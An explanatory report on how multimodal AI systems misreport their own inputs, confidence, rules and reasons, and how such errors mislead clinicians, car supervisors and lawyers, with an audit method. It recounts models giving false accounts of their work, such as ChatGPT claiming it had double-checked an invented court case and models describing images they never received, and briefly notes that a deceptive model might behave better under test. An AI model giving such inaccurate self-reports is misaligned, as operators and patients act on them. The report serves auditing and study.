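# Miscalibrated self-knowledge in multimodal AI systems used in medicine, safety and law

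## Self-reports of multimodal models and the ways they can be wrong

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes images, video or audio as well as text. A vision-language model (VLM) is a multimodal model that takes images and text and answers in text. A radiologist may read a VLM's draft report on a scan, a safety driver may supervise a car that relies on a VLM, and a lawyer may ask a VLM whether a photograph is genuine. The *operator* is the person who acts on the output or supervises the system.

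A *self-report* is any statement a model makes about its own input, ability, confidence, rule or reasons. For example, a model may write that it has examined the scan, that it handles scans of this type well, or that it is 90% sure. Self-reports could help operators decide which outputs to check, but self-reports are often wrong, for reasons that begin with how a VLM produces text.

### From an image and a question to a sentence

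Vo (2026) describes the usual design in *From Pixels to Prompts*. A visual encoder cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each square into a list of numbers. It then adjusts each list in light of the others, so that each also carries information about the square's surroundings. These lists are *visual tokens*. The question becomes tokens too, one for each word or piece of a word. In the common layout described in the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), a language model receives both kinds of token as a single stream and outputs only text tokens.

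The language model generates tokens one at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by these probabilities, then adds it to the text before the model computes the next set. Asked whether an X-ray shows a fracture, the model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3. If the software picks "Yes", the user sees that word but not the 0.7, which is the *answer probability*.

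When the user asks how sure the model is, the same loop runs again, and no step in it looks up the 0.7 from the earlier computation and prints it. The model computes which tokens are likely to follow such a question, and "90%" may be likely only because figures like that are common in the training text. The earlier computation can influence the new figure, since the same network processes the same stream, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will.

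Standard training doesn't force a model to rely on the image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) analysed the usual objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the recorded answer. They proved that a model that ignores the image falls short of the best possible score only by the information the image adds about the answer beyond what the question provides. This can be very little. Across their ten test domains, the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points. Training sets also pair each question with its proper image, so the model is never trained on blank or mismatched images for which the right response is to decline.

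Much of what models write about themselves is probably imitation. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan consider mimicry of the many human accounts of writing in its training text by far the most plausible explanation.

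On one definition, a self-report is introspective only if it is accurate and a causal process connects the internal state to the report. Accuracy alone is not enough. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its own architecture.

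Sometimes a model's self-report is causally connected to the state it describes. Comșa and Shanahan told another Gemini model that it had a sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is, and asked whether the setting was high or low. At a low setting, the model answered correctly and cited the consistency of its recent responses. At a high setting, it denied having such a parameter. The causal route ran through the model's own earlier output and worked only at the low setting. Researchers still dispute whether models have any more privileged access to their own states, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, judge the evidence insufficient. An auditor can make progress without settling that dispute, because outsiders can check most self-reports against events.

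### Five kinds of self-report

| What the self-report is about | Example | Observation that would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What the model was shown | "The X-ray you uploaded shows a shadow on the left lung." | The upload failed, or the file held a different image. |
| How well it can do a task (an *accuracy forecast*) | "I would get about 80 in 100 of these chart questions right." | On a marked set of such questions, the model gets 55 in 100 right. |
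| How sure it is of an answer (*stated confidence*) | "I am 90% sure this mole is benign." | Of all the answers it gives at 90%, only 60% are right. |
| Which rule it applies (a *stated rule*) | "I flag a car as too close when the gap is under two seconds." | It lets a one-second gap pass. |
| Why it acted | "I braked because of the cyclist on the right." | With the cyclist edited out of the video, it brakes just the same. |

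A single log entry can be enough to disprove a model's claim about what it was shown, but someone has to check the log because the error is not visible in the answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models visual questions with no image attached, and every model they tested confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. They point out that if a patient's skin photograph failed to upload, the model could suggest melanoma without any sign that it had received no image.

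Checking a model's forecasts or stated confidence requires many cases. One wrong answer given with 90% confidence doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated, since a well-calibrated model gets about one in ten such answers wrong. To check a forecast, the auditor has to record the model's predicted score before it attempts any of the questions, and then mark the answers. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) did this for 33 models. One of them, GLM-4.6V-Flash, predicted 80% on questions about spatial relations and scored 88%, but predicted 82% on visual mathematics and scored 52%.

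A single decision can refute a model's stated rule, but only if the rule is definite and someone can measure the case independently. A rule such as "I weigh the overall picture" can't be refuted this way because it is compatible with any decision. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) could test models' colour thresholds because they had coloured a known share of each drawing themselves.

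A model's stated reasons for its answers are the hardest self-reports to check. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) treats these explanations as hypotheses to test. The procedure collects a model's answer and explanation, identifies the visible things the explanation cites, edits them with an image generator, and compares the new answer and explanation with the old. An unchanged answer is evidence against the stated reason, but it is not always decisive. For example, if a red light and a cyclist were each enough to make a car brake, the car would still brake with the cyclist removed, even though the cyclist may have contributed to the original decision. A careful test therefore has to edit the possible causes both separately and together.

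In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested whether VLMs can report which input determined their answer. They gave ten VLMs a film's plot summary and poster, asked for the film's genres, and asked what answer each input would have produced alone. Then they ran the models on each input alone. According to the models' accounts, the summary was the single decisive input for 48.8% of films, compared with 25.5% in the actual runs. Neither input alone reproduced the joint answer for 38% of films, but the models' accounts implied this for only 14.3%.

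### Three faults

A test that catches one way of being wrong can miss the others entirely, so it pays to keep three faults apart.

A model's confidence can be too high or too low overall. *Calibration* is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. When a calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of many answers, about 80% of them are right. Forecasts of accuracy can also be too high or too low overall.

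Confidence can also have poor *discrimination*, meaning that it fails to rank right answers above wrong ones. A model that reads 100 scans, gets 80 right, and reports 80% confidence in every reading is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a radiologist find the 20 wrong readings. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about any constant confidence equal to overall accuracy. A model that reports 99% confidence in every right answer and 95% in every wrong one is badly overconfident about its errors, but a radiologist who knew to recheck everything below 97% would catch them all. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration for deciding which cases to check.

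An accurate average forecast can likewise hide errors in how a model ranks its abilities. In Kim and Moon's study, GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average accuracy of 86% and achieved 87%. It expected to do worst at finding small details in high-resolution images, but its 94% on that task was one of its best scores. A hospital or carmaker that looked only at the average would have judged the model's forecasts excellent.

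In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked a small VLM to name the food in photographs, choosing from four options, and degraded the photographs in various ways. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. On clean photographs it was right 99% of the time, so its confidence happened to look fairly well calibrated. Under severe darkness, accuracy fell to 22% but stated confidence was still 87%. In most conditions, a right answer had only about an even chance of having higher stated confidence than a wrong one, though some of these comparisons rest on only a few errors (the clean set of 100 contained one).

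The distinction also affects repairs, because rescaling confidence can change its overall level but can't add information about which answers are wrong. Ferdous fitted a standard rescaling correction on clean photographs, where it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9 points to almost nothing. Under severe darkness, the same correction widened the gap from 65 points to 76.

The third fault, which occurs mainly in reports of rules and reasons, is that the stated rule or reason does not govern the decision. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated rule or reason matches what determines the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes it from plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation can leave out the computations that produced the answer. Nemitz and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from consistency,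 which means that the stated rule stays the same across prompts and types of image, even if the model always breaks it.

Nobody can observe the whole computation, so most tests measure behaviour instead. Javadov and colleagues use the term *behavioural faithfulness* for agreement between a model's account and what the model does when someone changes the input accordingly. They make no claim about internal computation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and finds that models' explanations do help. This is compatible with the bad results, because an explanation can improve an observer's predictions on average and still be false about the particular scan a clinician has to make a decision about.

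A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated yet depend little on its written reasoning. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested two related vision-language models, one of them trained for calibration. They hid growing portions of each model's written reasoning from the step that produces the confidence figure. Confidence fell modestly as they hid up to three-quarters of the reasoning, then rose when they hid all of it. Yang and colleagues note that a model can score well on calibration by learning how often it is right at each level of difficulty, without checking its reasoning in each case. When a model reports "9 out of 10", an operator may therefore mistake its usual success rate on similarly difficult questions for an assessment of its reasoning.

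### Ordinary errors and deception

An ordinary error is a false statement about the world, while a mistaken self-report is a false statement about the model itself. A sentence such as "The X-ray shows a shadow on the lung" can be either. If the model received the X-ray and there is no shadow, it has made an ordinary error about the lung. If it received no X-ray, the sentence falsely implies that it did, which is a mistaken self-report whatever the state of the lung. Asadi and colleagues similarly distinguish a hallucination, in which a model invents details about an input it has, from a *mirage*, in which it invents the input.

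A model can answer a question correctly and still misreport how it reached the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that its model Claude added 36 and 59 using two paths in its network, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Conversely, a model that gives a wrong answer with 60% confidence may still have described its reliability accurately, if about 60% of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct.

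A false self-report is not necessarily deceptive. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) summarises the standard philosophical view that deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief, and lying means asserting something one does not believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) makes this measurable by comparing a model's belief with the facts to assess accuracy, and its statement with its belief to assess honesty. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) replaces intent with three conditions: the output gives the receiver a belief that conflicts with the system's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action actually or potentially benefits the system.

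Ferdous's small model is hard to classify under these definitions. Its answer probability usually separated right answers from wrong ones very well, but its stated confidence barely did. Ferdous attributes this to training, which left the model with a stock confidence figure that it gives for almost every answer. This explanation is likelier than concealment and requires no motive. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) sensibly counts an error as deception only when there is evidence of deliberate misleading; a contradiction alone is not enough. None of the findings above includes such evidence, so the self-reports should be called mistaken.

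The operator who accepts a bad output suffers the same harm whether the model is mistaken or deceptive, but the difference matters to the auditor. A model with a mistaken habit will probably show it on test cases too, so a good sample of cases can reveal it. A deceptive model might behave better under test than in use, and the survey calls for adversarial evaluation to catch that. The audit described below is designed to detect mistakes.

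### The order of the audit

Before testing, the auditor works out what a clinician, safety operator or lawyer would do in response to each self-report, because that determines which mistakes matter. The auditor first tests whether the model registers what image it has received, because a model that answers from the question alone can still score well, and all later results would then describe guesswork. Next, the auditor tests the model's forecasts of its own accuracy, made before it attempts the task, and then the confidence it states with each answer. The auditor can then use these results to choose a signal for *hand-over*, the passing of a case from the model to a person or a stronger system.

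The auditor next tests the system's stated rules and stated reasons, since both require changing the inputs and watching the decisions. Verdicts on photographic evidence get a separate test, because a court may need to know what the system examined in a single picture, how sure it was and on what grounds. The organisation decides on release only after these tests. The checks continue while the system is in use, as cameras, patients and roads become less like the cases in the test set.

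## How a wrong self-report misleads a clinician, a safety operator or a lawyer

A model's mistake does harm only if the operator misses it, and a false self-report distorts the operator's decision about how closely to check. Suppose a model misreads 10 scans in every 100, and a radiologist rechecks a random half of its readings and catches every misreading among them. The radiologist will miss about 5 errors. If the model reports 95% confidence in every reading, and the radiologist therefore rechecks only one in ten, the radiologist will miss about 9, although the model is no less accurate than before. If the model instead expresses doubt about 8 of its 10 misreadings, and the radiologist rechecks those readings, the radiologist will miss 2.

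The numbers are illustrative, but researchers have long documented the tendency to skip checks. *Automation bias* is the habit of accepting machine output too readily. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of it in aviation, medicine and military work. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they found that people are especially likely to skip independent verification under mental load. A tired radiologist with a long queue is therefore more prone to automation bias than a participant in a quiet experiment.

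### What people infer from a model's words

Operators rarely see a model's answer probability, so they judge its confidence from its prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgments with the models' own probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from three language models and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Discrimination was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People's estimates scored about 0.6, while the models' own answer probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

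In a second experiment, another 179 people read explanations in three tones ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure", "sure") and three lengths. Both tone and length affected how likely people thought the answers were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the tone matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

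Their decisions did not improve, however. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and when they rejected a model's answer they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. Knowing which answers to doubt helps only people who can find better ones. A radiologist can reread the scan and a lawyer can look up the case, so both have more to gain from accurate reports of a model's uncertainty than these participants did.

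*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how an AI's stated confidence affects people's use of its advice. In the experiment, 126 people picked which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI suggestion with a confidence percentage, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. When its stated confidence averaged 70%, matching its accuracy, the AI's help raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. When it averaged 80%, people adopted the AI's advice more often, including its wrong advice, and gained only 7.2 points, about two-fifths less. Only 26% of that group noticed that the AI was overconfident.

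### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Professional training reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. They rated each image on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment shows how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice. Results could differ in a clinic where the AI errs less often than 12 times in 40.

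*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with at least one CT or MRI image. It randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of real advice from GPT-4, a multimodal model. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 25% to 31% of the time if they saw a plain diagnosis, 63% to 80% if they saw a ranked list of five diagnoses, and 30% if they saw step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning had an accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone.

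Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but it is safer to conclude that the format of the advice can change how many errors radiologists miss. Their conclusion may be right, but one of their results fits it poorly. When the diagnosis was correct, radiologists given step-by-step reasoning followed it 94% of the time if the reasoning contained errors and 91% if it didn't. The figures for wrong diagnoses also come from four to seven cases per format.

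A stated percentage can mislead doctors in the same way. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of invented breast cases, each with the AI's estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation. For malignant cases, residents in their first three years chose the right management 92% of the time when the estimate was sound and 48% when it was wrong, though each of those figures covers only about 25 decisions. Residents in their fourth and fifth years stayed accurate, at 88% and 96%.

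Teaching doctors about AI is not enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a study that recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. After adjustment, that group's diagnostic score was 14 points lower than the other group's.

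Citations are also a kind of self-report, since they imply that the answer comes from the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The assistance corrected 110 wrong answers and made 23 right ones wrong. When physicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they judged that no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where they judged that one did. The citations may not have caused this difference, because physicians who were already half persuaded may have judged the sources more generously.

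The operator may then pass the model's unearned confidence on to others. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, AI support made dental students and general dentists more confident in both their right and their wrong readings of early tooth decay, and the difference in confidence between right and wrong readings shrank. A colleague who later reads a confident diagnosis in the record has less reason to check it.

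### When stated doubt helps

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a puzzle to compare the same error with and without an expression of doubt, which none of the experiments above did. In the puzzle, a person describes a piece and the vision-language model GPT-4.1 places it on a board that the person can't see. The researchers showed 210 people recorded moves, only 36% of which were right, and asked whether they would accept each one. Every group judged the same moves, and only the message or the view of the board differed.

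| What participants had to go on | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with doubt added to about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubt added wherever the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

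With the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Of the wrong moves to which the researchers attached a doubt, people accepted 34%, compared with 59% when the same moves came with only a description. This is the best direct evidence here that an error is worse when it is stated confidently than when it is stated with doubt.

The researchers could place those doubts accurately only because they knew which moves were wrong. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, 13 of the 42 doubts landed on right moves, and acceptance of those moves fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong moves that had no doubt attached rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. If that small rise is real, hedging on some moves makes people more likely to accept the errors a model doesn't hedge. Poelitz and colleagues warn that badly placed doubt can do more harm than good, which their data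 suggest but don't establish. Participants who saw these doubts thought the model sounded much less confident than did those who saw only descriptions, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many moves they accepted or in how well they told right moves from wrong ones.

When a system expresses as much doubt about its right answers as its wrong ones, people mostly accept fewer of both. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 400 people that tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally didn't help people accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. General warnings may also fail to lower acceptance enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*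 cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice after learning that the system was unreliable.

One trial had a more promising result with case-by-case warnings that did not rely on the answering model's self-assessment. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, with the colour set by the average rating from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The trial tested both additions together, so it can't show which one helped.

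### Three paths from a false report to harm

A patient's chest X-ray shows a tumour, but the clinic's software drops the image during upload and sends the model only the typed request, which mentions a cough, a fever and suspected pneumonia. The model reports signs of pneumonia in the left lung. The physician expected this finding and prescribes antibiotics without opening the image.

Separate studies show that models describe images they never received and that radiologists follow wrong findings even with the image in front of them. No experiment described above gave a clinician a finding about a scan the model hadn't received, so it is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that clinicians would follow such a finding. The model can base the invented finding only on the request, so the finding will tend to agree with what the physician already suspects. A physician who hasn't opened the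 image also has even less chance of catching the error than Dratsch's radiologists had.

A remote supervisor watches several automated cars. One of them slows at a junction because of the vehicle in front. It has not registered the red light, but its display reads "Slowing for the red light." The supervisor concludes that the car handles traffic lights and turns to another screen. At the next red light there is no vehicle in front, and the car drives through.

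This path is entirely inferred, as none of these experiments involved driving. The puzzle study is the closest analogue, since its participants also had to use the model's messages to judge actions they couldn't see, and the original messages didn't help them spot errors. But they had time to think and nothing at stake, whereas a supervisor has seconds and may have several cars to watch. The effect of a false reason is also delayed here, because the car did nothing wrong at the first junction and so there was no error to catch when the explanation appeared.

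The legal example is historical and involves only text. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court, a lawyer named Schwartz prepared a legal argument that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT, and his colleague LoDuca filed it. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions, *Varghese*, was real. eDiscovery Today (2023) reproduces the reply, in which ChatGPT claimed to have found, "upon double-checking", that the case existed and was available in legal databases. The reply contained both a false statement about the law and a false self-report about having checked.

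The court record documents this false assurance and the unchecked filing, but it doesn't establish that one led to the other. Schwartz's affidavit of 25 May strongly suggested that he had asked before the filing. On 6 June he declared instead that he had asked only after the court's order of 4 May, when he already suspected the answer, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion. The judge found that these shifting accounts damaged his credibility and supported a finding of bad faith. Before the order, Schwartz had read the airline's brief saying that the cases could not be found, and had looked for *Varghese* himself without success.

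Lawyers have continued to file AI-generated text without checking it. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit later ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for failing to verify a brief drafted largely with AI and for not being forthcoming about it.

### Operators who discount the model

Many operators resist AI advice, and some resist it too much. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 120 of the 5,264 predictions shown to pathologists were wrong. Only 12 readings, equal to a tenth of the number of wrong predictions, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. This is far better than the mammography result. The gap has no single explanation, because the pathologists used a real system that was seldom wrong, and the two experiments also differ in task and definition of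 harm.

Real systems can also do more good than harm despite automation bias. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI assistance led residents to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a correct one in 1.5%.

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely. Half said they trusted the tool when it agreed with their own interpretation, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. If they behave as they say, they are well protected against a surprising error but much less protected against an invented finding that matches the scan request. They would also miss the tool's corrections of their own mistakes.

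Overall accuracy figures can hide the harm done when people reject good advice. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received multimodal advice that was right 75% of the time. In one condition, they followed 67.8% of the right advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. Out of every 100 pieces of advice, they therefore rejected about 24 that were right and 11 that were wrong. Making them more sceptical in general would have made their results worse. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. A similar rejection of good advice may explain that result.

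Too little stated confidence has the same effect. In the city-photograph experiment, the group that saw an average confidence of 60% gained only 6.5 points from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 new participants, who learned whether the AI's confidence was too high or too low and received feedback on each practice answer. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the fault. But they also trusted its answers less and rejected more of the good ones, so the information and feedback did not significantly improve their results.

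### Ranking self-reports by consequence

An auditor can't test every statement a model might make about itself with equal care. The harm that a false self-report causes over a year is roughly a product of four quantities:

harm = times the model makes the report × share of those reports that are false × share of false reports that operators accept × damage per accepted false report

Before testing, the auditor doesn't know the second quantity and can't borrow the third from the literature. In the puzzle study alone, acceptance of the same wrong moves ranged from 30% to 78% depending on what people saw. The auditor should therefore assume at first that the report is false and that nobody checks it, and rank by what follows:

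1. Collect the self-reports that the system gives in ordinary use, including those it only implies. A finding implies that a scan arrived.
2. For each one, ask an experienced operator what they would do if they believed it and what they would do without it. If the two are the same, the report goes to the bottom of the list.
3. Write down the worst realistic result of acting on a false report. Do the same for false doubt, which may cause an unneeded biopsy or lead the operator to ignore a correct alarm.
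4. Sort by severity. Among equally severe results, put first the reports that affect more cases, and then those that leave less time to undo the damage.

The example below mixes settings to show how the order comes out. A real audit would rank the reports of one system.

| Rank | Self-report | What the operator stops doing | Result if it is false | Cases affected | Time to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
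| 1 | "I reliably detect bleeding on head scans." | The hospital drops its second reading. | Patients die of missed bleeds. | Every head scan | Hours |
| 2 | "Slowing for the red light." | The supervisor stops watching how the car handles lights. | The car hits someone at a later junction. | Every light where the fault appears | Seconds |
| 3 | "This scan shows no bleeding", when no scan arrived | The doctor doesn't open the scan. | A patient with a bleed goes home and dies. | One patient per failed upload | Hours |
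| 4 | "I am 90% sure this mole is benign." | The doctor doesn't order a biopsy. | A melanoma spreads and kills the patient. | One patient per false assurance | Months |
| 5 | "I double-checked that this case exists." | The lawyer doesn't look it up. | The court sanctions the lawyer and the client's argument fails. | One filing | Until the other side looks |

The accuracy forecast comes first because an organisation may use it to set a policy, and one false forecast could then lead it to drop a check on thousands of cases. An auditor who considered only single outputs would probably put it near the bottom.

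Once the tests have measured how often each report is false, the auditor can recalculate the product with those rates and sort the reports again. A report that would do grave harm if false, but is false only once in 100,000 uses, may then rank below a less harmful one that is false once in ten. The acceptance rate should come from the organisation's own operators, working with the display and caseload they will have in practice.

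## Testing whether the model knows what image it was given

An auditor can test what a system does when an upload fails by making one fail on purpose. In an *image-removal test*, the auditor asks the same question several times, changing only the image, and compares the answers. This requires no access to the model's internals, though *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes a way to use them to detect invented images.

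### Running the test

The auditor collects questions with known answers from the system's ordinary work and asks the system each one under five conditions. The prompt, settings and software stay as they are in daily use.

| Image sent with the question | What the condition isolates | What a sound system does |
|---|---|---|
| The real image | Accuracy in normal use | Answers from the image |
| No image | Whether the model registers that nothing arrived, and how much it can guess from the words | Reports that no image arrived and gives no finding |
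| A blank image of the same size | Whether the model registers an image's content, since a file did arrive | Reports that the image is blank and gives no finding |
| An unrelated image, such as a photograph of a cat | Whether the model notices the wrong kind of image | Reports what the image shows and gives no finding |
| Another patient's image with the opposite label | Whether the answer follows the finding in the image | Reverses its answer |

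"Opposite label" means the right answer to the question changes. If the original X-ray shows a fracture, the replacement shows the same body part without one. The system should answer for the new image, because you can rarely tell from the picture that it belongs to the wrong patient. Ordinary software has to catch that mistake by comparing identity numbers.

Test results depend on what replaces the real image. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose VLM with 7 billion parameters on 400 medical questions. It got 56.5% right with the real images, 43.5% with uniform grey images and 34.5% with no images. A model can also pass with blank images but fail with plausible ones. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models to decline when the evidence was missing. Afterwards, the models no longer invented findings for blank images,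 and their remaining failures involved genuine images of the right kind that were not the ones the questions were about. However, the models also declined to answer questions about some valid images.

Opposite-label images need to be chosen carefully. Zafar and colleagues also replaced images with similar-looking ones, which lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. The medical models may use images more than this suggests, because some replacements may not have changed the right answer. The replacements appear to be images whose recorded answers differed from the original's, but those answers may have been to different questions.

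For every run, the auditor separately records whether the answer is right, whether the text mentions a problem with the image, and what the model enters in any form fields. The auditor should also run some conditions twice, because models vary from run to run. *Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) reports that two identical runs of a leading VLM gave the same verdict on 57 of 60 questions with the real image and 55 of 60 with a blank one. A change of a few percentage points between conditions may therefore reflect only this variation. Even a system that passes 300 blank-image runs without a failure could still fail about 1% of the time.

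### Descriptions of missing images

Asadi and colleagues obtained the average mirage rates above 60% with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions split evenly across 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 judged the answers, and an answer counted as a mirage only if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. This method favours the models, since even a slight hedge kept an answer from being counted.

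The models invented specific details. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. An instruction to "base your statements on the visual evidence" made mirages more common, and most models then produced them 90% to 100% of the time.

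To see which diagnoses a model invents, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose an image that was missing. They did this 200 times for each of five image types: skin mole, ECG (a trace of the heart's electrical activity), brain MRI, chest X-ray and pathology slide. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common answers, but more answers named a disease. Frequent answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. An invented result can also be falsely reassuring, as when GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality on a chest X-ray it had never received.

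### Leaked answers and false reports

Asadi and colleagues also tested how well models do on standard benchmarks without the images. A model's *mirage score* is its accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. Four leading models had average mirage scores of 70% to 80% across six benchmarks. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

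They then trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The benchmark is flawed because the model could infer many answers from patterns in the wording, without seeing the X-rays.

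High accuracy without images doesn't show that a model misreports its input. A model could correctly state that no scan was attached and still give the right diagnosis because the history suggests pneumonia. Most of the benchmark prompts ruled out such a reply by requiring a single option letter or a few words. Phantom-0 tests for misreporting, but it can't reveal leaked answers, because a question about a missing image has no right answer. The remedies also differ, since a leaky benchmark needs new questions and a model that misreports its input needs retraining or software that checks for the image.

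Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Readiness* that answer options can help a model answer questions about an image it hasn't been given. They tested GPT-5 on 175 *New England Journal of Medicine* questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 37.7% without images, whereas random guessing among the five options would score 20%. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without images fell to 20%. With images, the same change raised its score from 66.3% to 90.9%. GPT-5 had apparently been guessing from familiar combinations of questions and options.

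Text can also contain real clinical information. On a set of cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, GPT-5 scored 86.6% with images and 82.9% without. A good doctor might also reach many of these diagnoses from the case history alone, so the small drop doesn't necessarily indicate a fault in the model. But a hospital can't use a score on such cases as evidence that the model reads images well.

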